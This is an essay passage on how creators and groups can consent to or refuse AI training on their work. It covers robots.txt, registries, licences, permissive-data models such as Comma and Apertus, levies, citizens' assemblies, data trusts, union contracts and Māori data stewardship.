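Whoever runs the motorcycle forum writes its robots.txt file, and their interests may be quite different from the poster's. A platform that sells its archive may block crawlers only to protect the price of the poster's answers. Several newspapers, including *Le Monde* and *The Times*, block other AI companies' crawlers but admit those of OpenAI, which has licensed their work. The file would be the same whether a journalist there objected to both decisions or welcomed both. Keller and Thomson warn developers that a preference in robots.txt shows only what the server's operator wants.

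Many site operators don't write their own rules for blocking AI training. Meng Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, studied 14,638 sites that block Google-Extended, the control that keeps a site's text out of Gemini's training. Nearly two-thirds of them used a ready-made list that Cloudflare's customers can switch on in one click. Switching it on is a real decision by the operator, but poor evidence of what the people who wrote the pages want.

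Site operators mostly want visitors. On 31 August 2026 Google let every site leave its AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, without losing its place in the ordinary results. A week later AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of the AI-blocking sites in the study, and there was no sign of departures by mid-November. Liu suggests that an AI Overview sends a site some readers, whereas training may bring it nothing, and that a site that leaves gives up its place to a competitor. Staying therefore makes business sense for a forum's operator, but the forum poster earns nothing from the forum's visitors.

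People with their own websites often can't use robots.txt. *Somesite I Used to Crawl* (2025), a survey of 203 professional artists combined with measurements of websites, found strong demand for something like it. But many of the artists had never heard of robots.txt, and others used hosting services that didn't let them edit the file.

### Registries and printed refusals

A registry lets creators refuse AI training in one place, wherever copies of their work are. Spawning, a company founded by artists, built one for images. In 2023, Stability AI agreed to leave out about 80 million registered images when it trained a version of its image generator. OpenAI promised creators a tool called Media Manager by 2025 and missed the deadline.

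The Do Not Call list has been a successful registry of refusals in the United States since 2003. It holds more than 250 million phone numbers, and telemarketers who ignore it risk heavy fines. It is hard to copy for AI training because a novelist's book exists as many files under many names, while a phone number identifies one line. Developers that don't check for refusals also usually aren't fined.

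Individual permission is hard to manage in music. Daan Archer's company built an opt-out system for the Irish and Finnish music societies, and Archer describes it in the panel discussion *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025). The system had to match the song, its publisher and the recording, because different parties hold the rights to each. The company then telephoned 180 AI companies to tell them about the system, and half didn't answer. It is also hard to keep a refusal attached to the music, because, according to Archer, people adopted the lightest formats, such as MP3, which leave no room for one inside the file.

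Novelists can at least print a refusal in the book. For *Don't train your model on my novel*, Daniel Brown, Carolyn Lamb and Lauren Byl checked the copyright pages of recent novels on Amazon's Canadian site around New Year 2025. They found a refusal of AI training in 29 of 187 bestsellers (15%) and 13 of 77 new releases (17%), with hardly any difference between self-published and traditionally published books. Novelists can word their refusals as precisely as they like, and one statement also forbids software to summarise or remix the book.

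A refusal printed in a book may be the publisher's rather than the author's. Self-published authors usually write the statement themselves, but a publisher uses the same one for all its books. The notice in a recent *Dog Man* book for children forbids training without the publisher's written permission, so the publisher could still allow it over the author's objection. When Penguin Random House added a refusal to its books in 2024, the Society of Authors welcomed it but wanted authors' contracts changed too, according to The Bookseller's *Penguin Random House underscores copyright protection in AI rebuff*. A printed refusal has some force under the EU's right to reserve works if software can read the refusal, but it has no effect if a developer gets the text from a pirate site and never looks at the copyright page.

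### Licences and opt-in platforms

A paid licence is the only one of these methods that a developer has to obey, since a court can enforce the contract. Whether authors get a choice depends on whom the developer asks, as two deals from 2024 show. The academic publisher Informa sold Microsoft access to its books and journals, and many of its authors learned about it afterwards. HarperCollins wrote to authors of some older titles and offered $5,000 a book for three years of training, half of it for the author. Authors could refuse, and Daniel Kibblesmith, who writes comedy and children's books, replied in public that he would do it for a billion dollars.

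The HarperCollins offer passes nearly every test. It reached the author, named a period and a price, and bound the developer. However, it required effort for each title, which makes sense for a publisher's catalogue but hardly for a forum thread. The licensing market was also still small at the start of 2025. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) cites an estimate that the large AI companies had spent about $1 billion on licences, or 0.1% of what they expected to spend on AI.

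Opt-in platforms collect new material from people who choose to give it. Volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice have donated more than 30,000 hours of speech in over 100 languages by reading sentences aloud. For *WildChat* (2024), Wenting Zhao and colleagues gathered a million conversations by giving free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed that the researchers could record and publish them. Some people who couldn't afford the paid version may have felt they had little choice. But unlike most chatbot users, they knew what they were giving in exchange.

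A million conversations is plenty for post-training but far too little for pretraining. A company that says it could never build an assistant from willing contributors may be right about the web text needed for pretraining, but it may still be able to get enough conversations for post-training that way.

### What it would cost to ask everyone

Instead of relying on signals, a developer could contact each person whose work it uses, but tracing those who left no working email address would be impractical. Suppose a corpus holds a billion documents by 100 million people, a fifth of whom left a working address. Sending 20 million automated emails at a cent each would cost $200,000. If tracing each of the other 80 million people took half an hour at $30 an hour, it would cost $1.2 billion and occupy 20,000 people for a year. These rough estimates exclude answering questions, checking who wrote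 what, and paying contributors.

Asking everyone for permission would also take up their time. If a request takes a minute to read, 100 million people would spend about 1.7 million hours reading it, and as long again for each additional developer that asks. Most wouldn't reply. If one in ten said yes, the developer would keep a tenth of its corpus, and that tenth wouldn't be representative of the whole.

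Cost is a poor reason not to ask novelists for permission, though it is a good reason not to ask forum posters. Contacting the rights holders of 500,000 books, slightly more than the Anthropic settlement lists, would cost $25 million if each title took an hour's work at $50 an hour. That is less than 2% of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay.

### What a model loses

A few teams have tried to build a good model using only material they have permission to use, which developers often say they couldn't do. Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Colin Raffel and colleagues assembled *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it out of copyright or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. It includes old books, government documents, scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia. They used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights,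 one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

The second Comma model scored about 50% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model of the same size, trained on a similar amount of ordinary web text, scored about 46%. Comma did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scoring about 64% to Llama 2's 76%. That fits its corpus, which had a lot of formal writing but little casual writing from blogs and personal pages.

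Comma is much further behind newer models. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger open model from 2025, scored about 77% on the same exam. The best commercial models had passed 90% by then, and the leading models of late 2026 are well beyond that. Permission explains only part of the gap. Qwen's developers used 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Comma's, and the best commercial models are vastly bigger. But the amount of training data also depends partly on permission, because the Comma team had to repeat some of its sources many times to reach two trillion tokens.

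Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, followed a looser rule. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens of public data but left out sites that had opted out, and they applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 even to pages that crawlers had copied years earlier. The larger version, with 70 billion weights, averaged 67.5% on six tests of language understanding, compared with 67.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. Apertus was further behind in mathematics and programming.

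Some of the same researchers isolated the effect of the opt-outs in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), for which Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without data from the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The models performed almost equally well on general knowledge, but removing the major scientific publishers made them worse at biomedicine.

Developers therefore give up little by respecting opt-outs at present, mainly because most sites haven't opted out. Under opt-in, a developer would lose the data from every site whose owner had stated no preference, and its model would probably be closer to Comma than to Apertus.

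Opt-outs also change the mix of text available for training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets with high ratings for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, against 3.7% of those with low ratings. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that reputable news sites keep extending their blocks while misinformation sites mostly leave their robots.txt files unchanged. In FineWeb, a widely used corpus, the share of text from highly factual outlets fell by about two-fifths between the 2020 and 2025 releases. The blocks may not be the whole cause, since the web changed in other ways over those years. The share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose a little. Developers who can afford it can also correct for the loss by licensing text from good newspapers.

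Even the open licences behind the Common Pile don't amount to consent to AI training. Someone who put an essay online under an open licence in 2012 agreed to let strangers copy and adapt it, usually on condition that they gave credit. The author was probably thinking of teachers and translators, and a model trained on the essay gives no credit. Many contributors to question-and-answer sites accepted an open licence only because the terms of service required it. Still, unlike the novelist, these people agreed to let anyone reuse their work for nearly any purpose, which is close to blanket consent.

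### Permission when someone uses the model

Hutiri and colleagues want developers to check permission again each time someone asks a model for something. In their design, one program picks out the people and works that a request names. A second program looks them up in a registry where rights holders have set conditions, and anyone who isn't in the registry counts as having refused. Rights holders can change or withdraw their conditions later and see how often people have asked for their work.

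One example is a request to sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Grimes lets people use a synthetic version of her voice with songs they have written themselves, but not with somebody else's copyrighted song, a condition that a robots.txt file could not express. The system finds her conditions but no entry for "Rolling in the Deep", so it refuses. It then suggests a change that would be allowed, such as uploading an original song.

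The design has no rule for a song whose owners disagree, and nobody has decided who would run the registry or how it would work across countries with different laws. Famous artists would get most of the requests and money. A request for "a sad piano ballad" names no artist, so the check lets it through even if the model learned such ballads from singers who refused.

The proposal changes very little about training itself. Permission to train is still a single yes or no, and a refusal at the time of use doesn't remove a song from the weights unless the developer kept it in a detachable part of the model. The check also doesn't help contributors whom nobody asks for by name. Riders ask about carburettors without mentioning the forum poster, and no stranger will ask for the chatbot user's sister by name.

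### Payment without a veto

If asking permission is so hard, governments could let developers train on everything and make them pay. Copyright law already replaces permission with payment in some cases. Since 1965, Germany has collected a levy on recording equipment and given the money to the people whose work buyers are likely to copy. In the United States, anyone may record a new version of a published song without the songwriter's permission for a fixed fee of about 13 cents a copy. In December 2025, a committee of India's commerce ministry proposed a similar system for AI. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully obtained, owners couldn't refuse, and a central body would distribute a percentage of the developers' revenue to the owners.

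*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a "learnright", an exclusive right to license AI training that would let the owner refuse or name a price. The paper contrasts this with levies and compulsory licences, though people sometimes group them together. The authors expect a market to develop in which creators get a fair share. A learnright would make the novelist's position stronger and clearer, but it would not reduce the cost of finding people.

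A levy removes that cost for the developer and passes part of it to whoever distributes the money. The payments could be tiny. A 2% levy on $100 billion of yearly revenue would raise $2 billion, or $0.0002 a token if shared equally over a corpus of ten trillion tokens. The novelist would get $27 a year for a book of 135,000 tokens, and the forum poster would get about $3 for 99 posts of 150 tokens each. Paying by the token would also reward people for filling the web with junk. A fund could give more to books and journalism instead, but somebody would have to decide what each kind of writing is worth, and the poster would probably get nothing.

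Still, a levy is a reasonable answer to the complaint that companies profit from other people's labour, though not to the objection of someone who doesn't want to take part. The novelist who objects to what the model will generate isn't asking for $27, and a levy on private chats would just put a price on chatbot users' privacy without asking them.

### Does asking favour the rich?

Only the richest companies may well be able to afford to ask for permission. A company that expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI could find $1.2 billion to trace contributors, but a university couldn't. Established developers would also keep the text they took before sites began refusing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, and found that more than 20% of the text gathered before 2024 came from sites that now block the crawler that collected it.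 A newcomer that respects those blocks has to do without that text or pay for it, while its older rivals may already have trained on it.

Brookings replies that requiring technology companies to ask permission would force them to build tools that make asking easy, just as American copyright law led YouTube to build Content ID, which finds copyrighted material in uploaded videos. But Content ID is an imperfect example because YouTube gives full access mainly to companies with large catalogues. An individual musician usually has to go through a distributor or file complaints one at a time.

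But the present arrangement also favours the rich. Google can use websites' text in its AI Overviews without paying because it offers them visitors in return, and Liu notes that rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic can't offer comparable search traffic. Under any of these rules, large publishers have the lawyers to sign licences or sue. Lawmakers could reduce the harm to newcomers by exempting non-commercial research or by requiring licences to be open to every developer at the same price. Neither step would help forum posters, who each have too little to sell for a company to negotiate with them, unless thousands of them could bargain together.

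## Can a group consent on behalf of its members?

A developer can easily ignore one forum poster but would find it much harder to ignore everyone who has answered a question about motorcycles. Some researchers therefore propose that groups decide about AI training together, through an assembly, a trustee, a union or a tribe.

### Why one person's refusal does so little

Refusing consent may not protect a person if enough similar people agree. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, using Target's pregnancy predictions as an example. Target's analysts studied the few customers who had joined its baby shower registry, worked out what these women tended to buy, and looked for the same purchases in other customers' records. Staying off the registry didn't protect a shopper from these predictions, because Target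 had already learned the pattern from other women.

One person's refusal matters less when the people who consent are more representative of the population. If 1,000 randomly chosen people answer a yes-or-no question, the result is usually within about three percentage points of the true figure, whether the population is a hundred thousand or a hundred million. Likewise, a chatbot company with a million willing users can learn how people talk about bad knees without data from any particular user. A user who refuses still keeps their own words out of the model, so it can't memorise them, but it can still infer things about that user from what it learned from others.

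People who bargain separately also get a low price for their data. RadicalxChange's *Data coalitions and escrow agents* describes a race to the bottom, in which anyone who expects others to sell similar data does best to sell first, at a lower price. People who want to refuse have to find every model and opt out of each, as Salvaggio (2024) complains in *Context, Consent, and Control*.

Individual choices can add up to a refusal that nobody wanted. Sloan and Warner (2013), in *Big Data and the New Privacy Tradeoff*, imagine a community where everyone wants a telephone book but nobody wants to be listed in it. If each listing needs consent, there is no book, which everyone thinks is much worse than being listed. So a group might permit more training than its members would separately, as well as less.

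### A consent assembly, step by step

*From Clicks to Consensus* draws on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question and then make recommendations. Ireland has used them for same-sex marriage and abortion. In the paper's hypothetical example, a start-up offers several platforms money for their users' uploaded pictures. The users once agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but couldn't have known that image generators would exist. The platforms fear legal trouble and bad publicity, so they ask for an assembly, which the national data protection authority runs.

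The authority surveys several thousand people. It then picks members at random from both people who have uploaded photos and people who haven't, since someone without an account may appear in a friend's pictures. It also holds a separate assembly of women and racialised people, because AI systems have often harmed them. Real citizens' assemblies usually have 30 to 200 members, and the organisers match them to the population by age, gender and similar traits.

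Members hear from the start-up, which explains how it trains its models and what it wants to use them for, and from the platforms that hope to sell. Independent lawyers and engineers explain users' rights and the risks, and members who know little about AI get extra sessions. In the most thorough real assemblies, about 100 people spend around 20 days on a question, much longer than people spend on clickwrap agreements.

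The assembly can accept, accept with conditions, or refuse. In the story it refuses, because the users' original agreement didn't cover this purpose. The start-up may ask again about pictures that people uploaded after they knew about image generators, and a new group of members would decide.

The proposal does not require the start-up to follow the assembly's recommendations. Regulators and companies would receive them and should explain any departure. The paper suggests recording decisions in codes of conduct under the GDPR, with a body to enforce them, but companies choose whether to join such codes. It also suggests that lawmakers might one day make an assembly's approval a legal ground for using data.

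The case, including the refusal, is fictional, though an outside expert on citizens' assemblies checked that it was realistic. The nearest real exercises, such as the one that proposed principles for Claude, dealt with how a model should behave, not whose data it may learn from.

The voting rule could leave a clear majority's refusal without effect. The assembly would forward only recommendations that at least 75% of its members support. If 60% want to refuse training, it would make no recommendation, and the existing rule would stay in force. If that rule lets developers train unless someone stops them, they could still train.

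A random assembly can also miss a small group with a great deal at stake. Suppose one person in a hundred has as strong a reason to keep their face out of an image generator as the wedding guest hiding from a former partner. An assembly of 100 then has about a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99^100).

### Trusts, cooperatives and 15 choirs

Unlike an assembly, which breaks up after it decides, a data trust keeps managing the data. In *Bottom-up data Trusts*, Delacroix and Lawrence (2019) proposed that people pool their legal rights over their data and appoint a trustee to exercise them. The trustee would have to act in the members' interests, as the trustee of a family's money must. In a data cooperative, the members themselves decide who may use the data and how to share the benefits. *Terms of Care* (2026) calls trusts promising but warns of substantial legal and practical difficulties.

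Most experience with these arrangements comes from outside AI training. The Open Data Institute's *Data trusts* draws legal lessons from three pilots on wildlife crime, food waste and city services. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets its members choose which medical studies may use their data.

The British choirs that recorded a dataset for the exhibition *The Call* came closer to a trust for AI. In *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024) report that only 4% of the singers they surveyed were uncomfortable with the exhibition's artists training a model on the recordings, while more than 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so. Over 92% wanted credit for their choir, but only 34% wanted it for themselves.

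Hundreds of singers took part in the project, but only 37 people voted in an online poll about future uses. They fell into three groups, two of which opposed public sharing and commercial use. The researchers looked for points of agreement and suggested that, if the dataset were released, a Creative Commons licence allowing non-commercial copying with credit would suit it. Such a licence meets the objection to commercial use but does little to meet the objection to public sharing, since anyone may copy the material and the owner can't revoke the licence.

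The project's legal design protects dissenters better than the poll does. Serpentine, the London gallery behind the exhibition, would license the dataset and enforce the terms. Its authority would come from an agreement with the singers, based on each performer's own rights, and any singer could decline to sign. Soloists, whose voices are recognisable, could also ask Serpentine to exercise their data protection rights.

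### What a union can agree to

Actors have gone furthest with binding collective agreements about AI. The SAG-AFTRA magazine's *Summer 2026* issue (2026) reports that members ratified a four-year film and television contract in June, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favor. The contract added to their protections against AI. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) reports that a deal for television animation also added protections, and *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that members approved that deal in October.

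The actors' film and television contract binds even the roughly one in twelve voters who rejected it. The majority's vote sets minimum terms, but it doesn't give a studio permission to copy any particular actor. Under terms their union won after its 2023 strike, a studio that wants to create a digital replica of an actor's face or voice needs that actor's consent and must describe the intended use reasonably specifically. Critics objected that a studio could still make consent a condition of the job, which leaves an actor who needs the work with little choice.

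Members may also dispute whether their union consulted them. When SAG-AFTRA announced its voice agreement with Replica Studios in January 2024, it said affected voice performers had approved the agreement. Steve Blum, a well-known video game actor, replied publicly that, as far as he knew, nobody in that community had approved it.

### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Many Indigenous people argue that some data belongs to a group. *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (Sapignoli and Hudson, 2026) traces the CARE principles for Indigenous data to a 2018 workshop in Botswana. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles have no legal force by themselves, though several governments and international bodies have drawn on them.

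Te Hiku Media, a charity that tribes in the far north of New Zealand set up more than 30 years ago, has put similar ideas into practice. To teach computers to recognise spoken Māori, it asked people to read phrases aloud. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up and recorded over 300 hours in ten days. No company would pay much for one person's share, about seven minutes on average, but together the recordings were enough to train a speech recogniser.

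*Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* (Gazibara) reports that large technology companies then tried to buy the rights, and Te Hiku refused. A Te Hiku staff member said that these people had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation and now wanted to sell it back "as a service". Te Hiku lets others use some of its tools, but *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) explains that they must first sign a binding agreement not to use them for surveillance, tracking or mining Māori data. The volunteers recorded their phrases under a licence of this kind, so each of them agreed to collective control.

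For some Māori, the volunteers' agreement might not be enough. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, a researcher, Shedlock, says that information about a family or tribe is "inherently collective". If so, a tribe that refuses to share its genealogies is making a decision about its own information, as the Havasupai might have done about research into their origins. A developer could then need the speaker's permission to use the voice and the tribe's permission to use the knowledge. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a similar approach by a university researcher, Keegan, who has withheld a Māori voice model from public release while discussing its guardianship with three tribes.

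Māori disagree about who may speak for the language. Taiuru, in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, argues that no person or tribe owns it, and that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest when it criticised Lionbridge, a translation company that also wanted to digitise the language. That is a fair point about Te Hiku's motives, though Te Hiku has a better claim to represent speakers than a foreign company does. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, also chairs the assembly of a northern tribe (Harley 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*). But New Zealand's privacy law doesn't recognise collective rights, as Kukutai points out, so Te Hiku has to rely mainly on contracts.

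| Form | Who decides | Tried for AI? | What a member who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent assembly | Randomly chosen people | No | Opt out, if the rules allow it |
| Data trust | A trustee | A prototype, with the choirs | Decline to sign, or leave |
| Data cooperative | The members | Mostly for other uses, such as medical research | Leave, or refuse a particular use if the rules allow it |
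| Union contract | Negotiators, then a members' vote | Yes, for replicas of actors | Refuse a replica, perhaps at the cost of a job |
| Indigenous stewardship | A body with ties to the tribes | Yes, for speech tools | Decline to contribute |

### When a member says no

Suppose an assembly of 100 considers the start-up's offer and 80 members say yes. If the assembly accurately represents 50 million people with pictures on the platforms, about ten million of them would have said no. The assembly has authorised the sale, much as a parliament authorises a tax, but those ten million people do not seem to have consented to it.

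Locke thought that a majority could consent for everyone. He wrote in the *Second Treatise of Government* that taxing a man requires "his own consent, i.e. the consent of the majority". He treated the two as equivalent because he assumed that each man had already agreed to join the community and accept its majority's decisions. A singer who signs the choirs' agreement has done something similar, and an actor who joins the union has done roughly the same, but the ten million people with pictures on the platforms haven't joined any such group.

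*From Clicks to Consensus* proposes letting individuals opt out of an assembly's decisions. This protects people who hear about the decision and act on it. For everyone else, the assembly's approval is only a default. It is a better default than the start-up would have chosen for itself, because the assembly's members had no stake in the sale and had heard the case against it.

Members' freedom to leave can also give a group a reason to keep its commitments. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) argues that a data trust which breaks its commitments will lose members, and with them its data and bargaining power. The threat of leaving is much weaker once a developer has trained on the data, because leaving the trust doesn't undo the training.

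Easy exit is less helpful to a group that wants to refuse. If a developer can pay a few thousand members to leave and sell separately, their work may be a good enough sample, and the tyranny of the minority returns. The group could prevent this by making its refusal binding on every member, but that would override a forum poster who would happily give ten years of answers to a free model. Overriding the poster seems a smaller wrong than training on someone's work against their will, since the poster loses only an opportunity.

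Another reply is to limit what a majority may license. A majority could reasonably settle the price, the form of credit, the length of a licence and which uses of the data are forbidden to every buyer. It should not be able to license a person's private chats, health details or recognisable voice without that person's consent. The actors' contract already divides decisions roughly this way. Real telephone books were still useful even though they left out people who asked to be unlisted.

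### Who could speak for the web?

The people who wrote the open web have no union, tribe or membership list. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local users had managed successfully, some for centuries. These groups tended to have clear boundaries around both the resource and the people entitled to use it. Both boundaries are hard to draw for the web. For example, a motorcycle forum may have posters in thirty countries, and a national assembly would represent only those in its own.

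Copyright law in some countries lets an organisation that represents many authors also license books by non-members, unless they object. The Nordic countries developed this approach, called extended collective licensing, and Norway's National Library has used it to put books online. Spain's government drafted a similar scheme for AI training in late 2024, then withdrew it in January 2025 after creators protested. A novelist might accept such a scheme from a respected authors' society, but forum posters have no comparable society.

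Smaller groups may be a better place to start. Ostrom found that large shared resources often lasted because small groups ran their own parts and cooperated through larger bodies. The regulars on a motorcycle forum could vote on licensing its archive, leave out the posts of anyone who objects, and join other forums to negotiate a price. The platform would first have to give up its right to sell the archive on its own, which it has little reason to do unless the law requires it or enough posters threaten to leave. Posters who had died or stopped visiting would have no vote, and someone who put up a single anonymous web page would have no group to join.
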